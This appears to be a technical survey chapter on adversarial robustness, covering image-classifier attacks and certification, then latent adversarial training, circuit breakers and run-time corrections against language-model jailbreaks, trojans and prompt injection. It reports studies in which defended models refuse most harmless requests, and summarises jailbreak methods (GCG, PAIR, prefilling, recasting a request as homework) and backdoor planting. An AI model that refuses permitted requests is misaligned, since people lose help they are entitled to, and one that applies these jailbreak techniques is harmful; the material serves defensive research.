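Researchers now usually test image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Its creators, Croce and Hein, ran it on 49 published defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), for all but one defence, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight.

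RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or under another attack, such as an adaptive one designed for a specific defence, if that has produced a lower figure. One entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second because an adaptive attack cut its accuracy to 73.10%. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, and the robust accuracy is against AutoAttack.

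| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, the 2017 PGD method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2, synthetic images and long training (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| WideResNet-28-10, synthetic images and diffusion features (2026) | 93.17% | 67.86% |
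| ResNet-18, module that rescales activations (2026) | 84.37% | 47.28% |

The 2025 result appears to be the highest yet. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Much of its robustness comes from extra data and computation. A smaller version reached 56.9% accuracy against 40-step PGD when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and 73.8% when nine-tenths of the training images came from a generative model. Extending the larger network's training from 2,000 to 10,000 passes raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 72.2% to 75.0%.

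The 2026 results in the table use smaller networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used an image generator's internal features to improve a strong existing method by about half a point. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised robust accuracy by three points over plain PGD training by adding a module that rescales activations.

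Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported the best 2024 result in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which measured how robustness grows with model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that robustness from such scaling plateaus near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. If so, part of the remaining gap exists because the bound permits some changes that alter what a person sees.

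### Proving robustness with random noise

AutoAttack can show that a network is vulnerable, but its failure to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. Randomised smoothing gives a proof for a modified classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the top class wins with probability $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the input shorter than

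$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in $\ell_2$ length can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $R$ is the certified radius.

In the proof, the most fragile classifier that gives the top class probability $p$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation. Moving the input by a distance $r$ towards this boundary lowers the top class's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $r=R$. Any other classifier with the same $p$ gives the top class at least this probability after the same perturbation. For example, if $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and the certified radius is 0.32. A perturbation of length 0.2 can lower the top class's probability to about 0.69 at worst, so it can't change the answer.

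In practice $p$ is unknown, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit from a finite sample. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99993. This caps the radius at about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 in the example.

A radius of 0.95 is too small to cover the leaderboard's bound, because changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. More noise would allow a larger radius, but only if the network could still recognise the images, and noise with $\sigma=0.25$ already shifts a typical pixel by about 64/255. The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, but it requires many runs of the network per image and usually reduces accuracy.

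### Why noise at a hidden layer needs a sensitivity bound

The same argument works if the noise goes into a hidden layer, but the certified radius $R_h$ then applies to activations. Dividing $R_h$ by $K$, the most that the earlier layers can stretch any change, gives a radius for inputs. With $R_h=0.32$ and $K=4$, the guarantee covers input changes up to 0.08. Without a bound on $K$, the guarantee covers no input changes, because a tiny change to the pixels might move the activation further than 0.32. The bound has to hold for every input within the certified distance, so a derivative at the original image isn't enough.

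PixelDP, a defence that Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues published in 2018, builds this condition into its design. It adapts differential privacy, a method for limiting how much a randomised program's output depends on any one record, and treats pixels somewhat like records. The noise has to be proportional to $K$, the sensitivity of the layers before it. If the noise is added directly to the image, $K$ is 1 when both changes are measured in the same norm. If it is added after a single linear layer and both changes are measured in $\ell_2$, $K$ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

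Multiplying the bounds of individual layers gives a bound for several layers together, but it is often far too large. For example, if one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the two layers together leave every vector unchanged, but the product of their bounds is 100. Noise near the input is therefore easier to certify than noise deep in the network.

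Adding noise without a certificate is much less reliable. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adding noise to an attacked CIFAR-10 image, or compressing it, raised accuracy from 0% to about 85% if the attacker didn't know about the defence. When the attacker planned for Laplace noise, accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 92.5% to 23.8%. Adding noise before every convolutional layer worked better, provided the network was also trained with it. Dziedzic and Krishnan judged noise at a single layer, as in PixelDP, ineffective in practice, so a network with a small certified radius may not resist strong attacks beyond it.

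### Reducing the cost of the inner search

Adversarial training is slow because each PGD step requires another gradient with respect to the input. In Johnson and Rim (2026), *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, one pass through the MNIST training set took 110.5 seconds with 40 PGD steps, compared with about 5.4 seconds for ordinary training.

One-step training takes less compute than multi-step training, but the network can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its fast base method avoided this failure only half the time. Adding a safeguard prevented it in all four test runs and gave a ResNet-18 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. Only multi-step PGD training did better in the paper's comparison,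 and it took several times as much compute.

Johnson and Rim tried to remove the search altogether by deriving sensitive directions from the network's weights and activations. For a vector $z$ entering a ReLU layer, let $v$ be the unit vector along its negative part. Then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=(I-vv^\top)z$$

For example, if $z=(3,-4)$, then $v=(0,-1)$, and removing the component along $v$ gives $(3,0)$. The identity comes from writing the ReLU in terms of the absolute value, which acts on $z$ like a mirror (Householder) reflection. Substituting this form at every layer splits the network into a fixed linear part and a correction that depends on the input. With $L$ layers of weights, the correction has rank at most $L-1$, so it responds to only a few directions.

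The method finds these directions by multiplying what each ReLU removed backwards through the earlier weight matrices. Multiplying it forwards through the later layers, without their ReLUs, gives matching directions in the logits. Training penalises the network if shifting its logits along those matching directions would change its prediction. The method therefore never perturbs an image or computes an input gradient, although its purpose is robustness to changed images.

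On an MNIST classifier with 784 pixel values, the expansion gave seven input directions. Removing these directions from AutoAttack's perturbations reduced their success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%. The expansion evidently captures much of what the attack uses. Training took about as much compute per pass as 2.8 PGD steps, and the 40-step version took 8.7 times as much compute as this training.

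The resulting network matched 40-step PGD training for changes up to 1.2% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, and three-step PGD training for changes up to 2%. Changes this small barely separate the methods. At 2%, the new method scored 98.97%, three-step PGD training 98.96% and 40-step training 99.02%, but even an undefended network scored 98.63%.

At 7.5%, the bound used to train the PGD models, the new method scored 94.9%, compared with 96.2% and 96.6% for the PGD models. At 15%, it scored nearly 16 points lower than 40-step PGD training. Larger changes switch more ReLUs on or off, which makes directions computed at the original image less accurate. The directions are also computed without the correct label, so they show where the output is sensitive but not where the nearest boundary lies. So far, the experiments have established the method as a less compute-intensive substitute for PGD only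 at very small bounds on MNIST.

### Lost accuracy and unfamiliar attacks

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, both with a perturbation bound of 8/255, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet with a bound of 4/255. About half the comparisons used a similar architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. Exact matches alone gave losses of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

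The loss in clean accuracy varies, and poor training settings can increase it without improving robustness. Wu and colleagues' transformer, which is not in Bunzel's collection, has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary model on RobustBench, though it is still 3.7 points below the best ordinary classifier that Bunzel lists. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable weight on keeping predictions stable under attack. In a smaller transformer, raising this weight from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 93.1% and slightly lowered robust accuracy.

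Protection also depends on which attacks the training covers. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier lost accuracy sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded its training bound. But training against one norm can also give substantial protection against another. Johnson and Rim's 40-step PGD model was trained only against $\ell_2$ perturbations, yet it kept 88.7% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.1, compared with 25.0% for the undefended network. Testing under one norm can still hide weaknesses, so *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, attacks models under three. Unanticipated attacks are harder to test for, which is one reason Casper and colleagues perturb activations instead of inputs.

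### Why text is harder

Because tokens are discrete, an attack on text can't simply follow the gradient as an image attack does. Suppose the nearest other token's embedding is 1 unit away and a PGD step has length 0.1. Rounding to the nearest token after each step returns the search to where it started. A larger step may reach another token, but its effect can differ greatly from the gradient's estimate. Attacks such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient therefore use gradients only to shortlist replacements, then run the model to test them. Some training methods combine these token searches with embedding perturbations, which take less compute.

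Text also lacks an agreed equivalent of 8/255. Deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if it changes every word. A limit on the number of edits would therefore allow some changes that should alter the answer and rule out some that should not. In a jailbreak, the attacker may be free to change all of the original wording as long as the model still gives the same harmful help.

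Changing a text's tokenisation, the way it is split into tokens, is one of the few input perturbations that leave the meaning exactly the same. For example, a vocabulary may contain "revolution" as one token and also "re", "vol" and "ution", which together spell the same word. Models normally train on only one standard split of each text. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) measured changes to the split by the number of inserted tokens and searched greedily for the split that most favoured a wrong answer.

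A one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words scored 94.0% when training and testing both used standard tokenisation. Splitting the text into tokens at random lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points, and adversarial splits lowered it to 6.1%. Fine-tuning on random splits, drawn uniformly from those with a chosen number of insertions, raised accuracy under attack to 69.6% without reducing ordinary accuracy. An earlier sampling method, which favoured some splits and could never produce others, gave less protection.

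This is a better result than Sutton and colleagues found for images, where training on random noise did little against adversarial perturbations. This may be because a text has finitely many splits, which share pieces, so random sampling covers the attacker's options better than it can in thousands of continuous dimensions. The greedy search may also miss the worst split, in which case the true robust accuracy is lower than 69.6%.

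Steger and colleagues also tried putting ten solved examples with random splits in the prompt, without changing the weights. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised accuracy on randomly split questions from 70.3% to about 81%. The adversarial version of the attack requires control over the token sequence, which an ordinary user rarely has because hosted services usually tokenise the text themselves.

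## The case for perturbing activations

Developers who search over inputs can train a network only against the failures they find, and some failures are very hard to find this way. For example, someone who poisons the training data can plant a trojan (also called a backdoor), which makes the model misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger such as a rare phrase. Developers who don't know the phrase will probably never test it. Advocates of activation-space methods hope to provoke such failures without the trigger, by perturbing the network's activations.

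### Provoking a failure without its trigger

Inputs can vary in a huge number of ways that don't matter to the task. Casper and colleagues argue that a network's later layers represent the concepts it uses in a more compressed and abstract form. Perturbing the activations in these layers may therefore trigger the part of the network that causes a failure, even if nobody knows which inputs would trigger it.

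As a toy example, suppose a trojan's trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. One hidden unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$, where $s$ is the number of trigger words in place, so it outputs 1 for the full trigger and 0 for anything less. Changing one word of an ordinary text leaves the output at 0, so a step-by-step search over inputs has no signal to follow, and there are 125 trillion possible sequences. Further training on clean text doesn't remove the trojan either, because the unit's outgoing weights get no gradient while its output is 0. A perturbation that raises the output to 1 exposes the misbehaviour, and training can then shrink those weights. A real trojan may involve many units, though, and a bounded perturbation may not reach the states that cause the failure.

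In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model often suppresses a harmful capability without removing it, which leaves it available to jailbreaks. They hypothesise that training with perturbed activations does more to remove the mechanisms behind the capability. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not examine those mechanisms directly.

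Casper and colleagues use internal perturbations only for training and do not assume an attacker who can change activations. We should therefore judge their method by how the model handles real inputs, not by how well it resists further internal perturbations.

### One step of latent adversarial training

With the outer minimisation included, the latent objective from earlier is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

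A training step first runs a batch of examples through the network up to the chosen layer. PGD then searches for the most harmful perturbation of each example's activation, using gradients that pass only through the later layers. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of ordinary activations in the batch, so that the attack is less likely to reach irrelevant regions of activation space. Finally, the training algorithm holds the perturbations fixed and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the correct answers.

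In the earlier example network, the activation was $(4,2,3)$ and the margin $\gamma=h_1-h_2+h_3$ was 5. With a bound of 1, the worst perturbation is about $(-0.58,0.58,-0.58)$, which lowers the margin to 3.27 and raises the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\gamma})$, from 0.007 to 0.037. Training then computes the weight update from this larger loss and the shifted activation $(3.42,2.58,2.42)$.

In a transformer, the perturbation usually goes into the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* estimates that searching for the perturbation with eight PGD steps takes about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. The paper proposes searching on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, and training only a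 small correction to the activations. For text classifiers, these changes cut the computation per step by 29.6% but moderately reduced robustness.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Casper and colleagues use untargeted attacks, which simply raise the loss on the correct answer. This requires no examples of the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues use targeted attacks, which push the model towards a particular unwanted reply. For a harmful prompt $x$, let $c$ be a safe reply and $r$ a harmful one, and write $P_\delta$ for the model's probabilities under the perturbation. The attack chooses $\delta$ to minimise

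$$-\log P_\delta(r\mid x)-\log\big(1-P_\delta(c\mid x)\big)$$

Training then adjusts the parameters to minimise the same expression with the two replies exchanged:

$$-\log P_\delta(c\mid x)-\log\big(1-P_\delta(r\mid x)\big)$$

Suppose an unperturbed model gives the safe reply a probability of 0.9 and the harmful one 0.01. The training loss is then 0.12, leaving little to learn. If the perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.5, the loss rises to 2.30, leaving much more to correct. The perturbation covers only the prompt's token positions because the attack and the training use different replies to the same prompt.

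A model trained on these terms alone could learn to refuse everything. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore add a term for ordinary prompts without perturbations. This term either trains the model on good answers or penalises it for departing from its original predictions.

They also compared the two kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Untargeted training reduced general performance less than targeted training did. It was about as good or slightly worse against most jailbreaks, but much worse against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply.

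### Perturbing embeddings instead of deeper layers

Embedding perturbations act before the model has combined the words. At a deeper layer, each vector already reflects the preceding text, so a perturbation there can act on more abstract concepts.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the embedding-space training loss that Xhonneux and colleagues introduced as

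$$-\alpha\,\log\frac{P(c\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{P(r\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}-\log P(y'\mid x')$$

Here $E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings, $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely, $\alpha$ is a weight, and $x'$ and $y'$ are an ordinary prompt and its answer. Xhonneux and colleagues set the bound for each token to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length and searched with ten gradient steps. Because the fraction can grow without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely, they reduced the gradient of either part by a factor of 1,000 once that part passed a cutoff.

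They found that models trained this way resisted text attacks not used in training, although they tested only 40 harmful requests. They also wrote 40 harmless requests, such as a request for a story, in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. A model trained with R2D2, the earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, often refused these harmless requests. The embedding-space models refused far fewer, a difference that testing only attacks would not have shown.

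Perturbed embeddings generally match no token, so it isn't obvious why training against them should protect a model from adversarial text. Fu and Wang studied a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. They proved an upper limit on the model's error when an attacker alters the last few examples, and showed that this limit falls as the training perturbations get larger. The limit also depends on the embedding matrix, and is lowest when the matrix doesn't stretch any direction by a very large or very small amount. Adding a penalty for uneven stretching improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in six real language models. The proof shows how protection can carry over from embeddings to inputs, but gives little indication of how much protection to expect in a chatbot.

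The benefit may also depend on the attack. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on a fixed set of written attacks, compared with 2.2% to 7.0% for six versions with trainable embeddings. MixAT combines embedding perturbations with some token-level attacks, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT's running time as comparable to that of embedding perturbations alone.

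### Early tests on trojans and unfamiliar attacks

In 2024, Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on three tasks. For each task, they planted eight trojans in a model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data while perturbing a hidden layer. They compared this method with adversarial training on inputs or embeddings and with adding random noise at the hidden layer.

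The image classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four of its trojans responded to a 64-by-64-pixel patch, and four to a natural feature already in some images. The researchers also tested it against 18 types of attack not used in training. They varied the perturbation bound and saved each model at several points, which gave a range of trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness. They compared methods by the area under the curve of best trade-offs.

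Latent training improved this area by 68% more than input training did for both the unfamiliar attacks and the patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. These percentages compare improvements in area and are not percentage-point gains in accuracy. At most saved checkpoints, input training had made the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

The gains were much smaller for DeBERTa-v3-large, which Casper and colleagues trained to recognise descriptions of people being injured. Perturbing the third of its 24 hidden layers improved results by 1.1% more than embedding-space training did for attacks written by people, and by 1.0% more for trojans. Embeddings are activations, so this experiment compares two depths in activation space, and only the image experiment compares activations with inputs. The researchers chose the layer by trying several and keeping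 one with good clean and robust results. Input training has no layer to choose, so the comparison somewhat favours the latent method.

The third model was Llama-2-7b-chat. Perturbing its fourth layer was at least as good as embedding-space training at making the model forget undesirable text. For removing trojans, the better method depended on the dataset, even though the trojans were identical. In some settings, training on clean text with latent, embedding or random perturbations made the trojans more entrenched. Developers who can't test for the trigger would have no direct way to notice this. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They found the latent method less predictable and harder to configure than embedding-space training.

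### Targeted training against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues applied the targeted version to jailbreaks later in 2024. They perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate bound for each layer, and combined this with embedding-space training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal training uses the same safe and harmful replies without perturbations.

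| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Embedding and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (token search) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example dialogues, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

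The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it at 63.9%. The success rates also depend heavily on the grader. With a different automatic grader, PAIR's success rate against the original model was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although the ranking of the defences stayed much the same. The researchers could still jailbreak the trained model by hand, for instance by presenting a request as history homework.

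It is unclear how much the deeper perturbations contributed. On Llama-2, embedding-space training alone cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 27.7% to 4.3%, and that of attacks using many example dialogues from 20.8% to zero. Perturbing the deeper layers as well gave the best average robustness, but embedding-space training had left little room for improvement.

The saving in computation over R2D2 is clearer. Embedding-space training took nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training, with or without the deeper layers, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. R2D2 took only about 36 times as many GPU hours as the combined method. Counting passes exaggerates the difference because it doesn't account for how many the hardware can run in parallel.

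### Removing backdoors and knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors from five language models without knowing the triggers. They knew roughly what the backdoors did, which was to make the models help with harmful requests, so they could target that behaviour. They trained the models to prefer harmless replies, with and without latent perturbations, and scored the replies with a model that rates safety.

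With one trigger present, the original score was −6.95. Ordinary preference training raised it to −1.27, and latent perturbations raised it to 2.78. In the least successful case, latent perturbations made the backdoor much weaker, raising the score from −4.59 to about zero. The backdoor still had an effect, since the same model scored 3.95 without the trigger.

Results were similar for unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. Zephyr-7B correctly answered 62.5% of a set of questions on hazardous biology, where guessing would give 25%. A standard unlearning method reduced this to 37.4%, and latent perturbations reduced it further to 26.9%. The researchers then retrained the models up to 20 times on the same two examples of the removed material. The scores rose to 63.0% for the standard method and 55.4% for the latent one. Across all their tests, this brief retraining recovered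 74.7% of the lost performance without latent perturbations and 59.9% with them, so most of the knowledge was evidently still easy to recover in both cases.

### Refusals and a smaller training set

The 2024 tests used models with at most eight billion parameters, and researchers have since tried the method on newer models of similar size. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses latent adversarial training to stop three language models from revealing private information. The attack perturbs activations at four layers spread through each model. Training ignores any token of the secret that the model already gives a probability below about 0.7%, so it doesn't keep suppressing text the model is unlikely to produce.

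Targeted latent training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, a side effect that general-knowledge tests can miss. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, gave 1,000 harmless but harmful-sounding requests to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The original model refused 53%. After targeted latent training on thousands of harmful prompts, it refused 99%. A model like this will do well on most jailbreak tests and can still answer multiple-choice questions about history, but it is of little use to someone with a legitimate question about medicine or computer security.

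Merzouk and colleagues propose training on personality statements instead. Their dataset contains 66 undesirable self-descriptions, such as "I insult people", each paired with a reply that disagrees. The attack perturbs the embeddings and the activations of four deeper layers to make the model agree, and training teaches it to disagree anyway. Each training step runs 16 PGD iterations and then four weight updates. After 30 steps, direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak rarely or never succeeded against Qwen3-8B. The model's scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, but it refused 66% of the harmless requests it was tested on.

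The method transferred to Mistral-7B without further tuning, but less completely. After eight steps, the success rate fell from 79% to 33% for direct harmful requests, from 73% to 25% for PAIR, and from 78% to 3% for GCG.

Merzouk and colleagues suggest that personality and the avoidance of harm share structure inside the model, but their control experiments complicate this explanation. Training the model to claim bad traits and deny good ones also eventually made attacks less successful, as did training it on shuffled labels or on statements about unrelated traits. These controls severely damaged the model's general abilities, which may have left it unable to give useful harmful answers. The content of the statements therefore mainly affects how much ability the model keeps. Merzouk and colleagues did not design an attack specifically against their method.

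### Rerouting harmful representations

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe representation rerouting in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. This method also trains on activations, but without an inner search for perturbations. They reason that many different jailbreaks have to produce similar internal states before the model can write harmful text. If training makes those states unusable, the developer doesn't need to predict the attack.

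It needs a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones. Let $h_0$ be an activation in a frozen copy of the original model and $h$ the activation for the same text in the model under training. The loss on a harmful text is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h,h_0)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the activations point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The ReLU makes the loss zero for negative cosines, so training doesn't push the activations past perpendicular. For instance, if $h_0=(3,4)$ and $h=(4,3)$, the loss is 0.96, and moving $h$ to $(4,-3)$ reduces it to zero. On ordinary texts, the loss is the distance $\|h-h_0\|_2$, which penalizes any change in the activations. Training starts with all the weight on the loss for harmful texts and ends with equal weight on both losses.

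If a model already refuses harmful requests, its refusals don't contain the harmful states that training is supposed to change. Zou and colleagues therefore delete the user's request and keep only the harmful reply. For such a model, they also add refusals to the ordinary set so that it keeps refusing.

The average success rate over nine attacks and unmodified requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with very little loss on capability benchmarks. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. R2D2 was still better against GCG, the attack it trains on. The finished model needs no extra computation when it runs.

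Zou and colleagues reported that attacks on the input embeddings succeeded 9.6% of the time against the rerouted Llama-3 model. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success rate to 100% with a few simple changes to the attack. This shows that the model could still produce harmful text, which undercuts the claim that rerouting removes the ability itself. It does not show that every jailbreak works, because an ordinary chatbot user can't edit embeddings.

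### Correcting jailbroken activations at run time

An operator can adjust the strength of a run-time correction without retraining the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) choose their correction with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is meant to stand for one concept. The dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 131,000 features.

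The method compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak. It averages each feature over the request's tokens in each version and takes the difference. A statistical test on 2,020 pairs identifies the features that the jailbreak consistently strengthens or weakens. At run time, the method shifts those features back towards their values in the plain request, which the model is more likely to refuse.

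Since the autoencoder turns features back into activations with a linear map plus a constant, a fixed shift in the features always adds the same vector $v$ to the activation. This is the activation addition described earlier, with the autoencoder used only to choose $v$. Computing $v$ in advance reduces the delay for the Llama model from 2.2 milliseconds per token to less than 0.1. It also means the correction applies to every token of every conversation, harmful or not, which helps explain why it affects ordinary use.

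For the Llama model, the jailbreaks weakened each of the 25 highest-ranked features, so the jailbreaks may work partly by suppressing signals that normally lead to a refusal. The features are hard to interpret. The automatic description of the top feature mentions freedom of speech, but the descriptions of others mention musicians and Java code.

### Costs on the same four models

Assogba and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training and circuit breakers on the same models and jailbreaks. Each cell in the table gives a safety score followed by an instruction-following score, both out of 100. The run-time correction shown is the strongest one that lowers none of their three measures of usefulness by more than 10 points.

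| Model | Original | Latent adversarial training | Circuit breakers | Run-time correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 53.9 / 65.7 | 91.3 / 44.6 | 83.2 / 46.3 | 63.3 / 56.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 56.2 / 81.1 | 99.3 / 25.7 | 87.4 / 35.0 | 70.5 / 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.5 | 99.8 / 17.4 | 74.3 / 85.3 | 74.1 / 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 / 80.2 | 79.5 / 76.5 | 86.2 / 77.0 | 70.4 / 72.8 |

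Latent adversarial training gave the highest safety scores on three of the four models, but it also did the most damage to instruction-following on those three. Part of the damage may have occurred because the objective Assogba and colleagues state lacks the term for ordinary prompts that Sheshadri and colleagues included to protect general performance. The results for Qwen show that the damage isn't inevitable.

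Circuit breakers look worse in the overall rankings of Assogba and colleagues than they do here, because those rankings include the fluency of replies to harmful requests. That fluency fell almost to zero on every model except Llama. But rerouting is meant to make such replies incoherent, so their low fluency is little evidence about ordinary use. The drop in instruction-following on the Gemma models is a real drawback. On Llama, circuit breakers caused no loss of performance but also added only about seven points of safety.

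The run-time correction is milder, and at this strength simpler defences work about as well. A prompt reminding the Llama model to behave responsibly raised its safety score to 77.3 with no loss of usefulness. Applying OpenAI's moderation filter to incoming prompts gave scores of 79 to 84 on the four models without changing their activations, although Assogba and colleagues did not measure how many harmless prompts it would block. Against PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the model's replies, the filter scored 36 to 39 and the correction 25 to 36. If the operator accepts a loss of up to 25 points on each measure of usefulness, the correction scores 63 to 68 on three of the models and 34 on the larger Gemma.

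## The case for perturbing parameters

Someone who downloads a model's weights can leave out a run-time correction or retrain the model. This is one reason to train a network to withstand changes to its parameters. Much of the research had other aims, however, and the literature often conflates the different aims.

Researchers who look for flat minima want better accuracy on new data, and nobody changes the weights after training. Engineers who compress a model or run it on imprecise hardware expect small errors in every weight and want the predictions to change little as a result. Developers who publish a language model have to expect that people will deliberately retrain it, with no limit on how far the weights move. The mathematics overlaps, but a method that works for one of these aims may do little for the others.

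### Sharpness-aware minimisation step by step

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the method that Foret and colleagues introduced, aims at accuracy on new data. The loss on new data is a slightly different function of the weights from the loss on the training data. If the weights sit in a narrow valley of the training loss, a small shift of the valley leaves them high on its wall, whereas the same shift of a wide valley matters much less. SAM therefore looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. For each batch of examples, it does the following:

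1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the batch's average loss at the current weights $\theta$.
2. Take a step of fixed length $\rho$ uphill, to $\theta+\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Go back to $\theta$ and take an ordinary downhill step from there, using the second gradient.

Suppose a model has two weights and the loss is $\tfrac12\theta_1^2+5\theta_2^2$, which curves ten times as strongly in the second direction. At $(3,0.4)$ the gradient is $(3,4)$, with length 5. SAM's uphill step, with $\rho=0.5$, leads to $(3.3,0.8)$, where the gradient is $(3.3,8)$. With a learning rate of 0.01, SAM then moves the weights from $(3,0.4)$ to $(2.967,0.32)$, while ordinary gradient descent would move them to $(2.97,0.36)$. SAM's step is twice as long in the sharply curved direction but only 10% longer in the other.

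In a real network, which has many minima, this makes it harder for training to settle in a narrow one. Foret and colleagues measured the largest curvature of an image classifier's loss in any direction as about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. Near a minimum, moving the weights by 0.05 in that direction would raise the loss by about 0.03 after ordinary training and 0.001 after SAM.

SAM's uphill step depends on $\theta$, so an exact gradient of the worst-case loss would include a term for that dependence. Foret and colleagues left this term out to save computation, and when they tried including it, the results got worse. This suggests that SAM's stated objective doesn't fully explain why it works.

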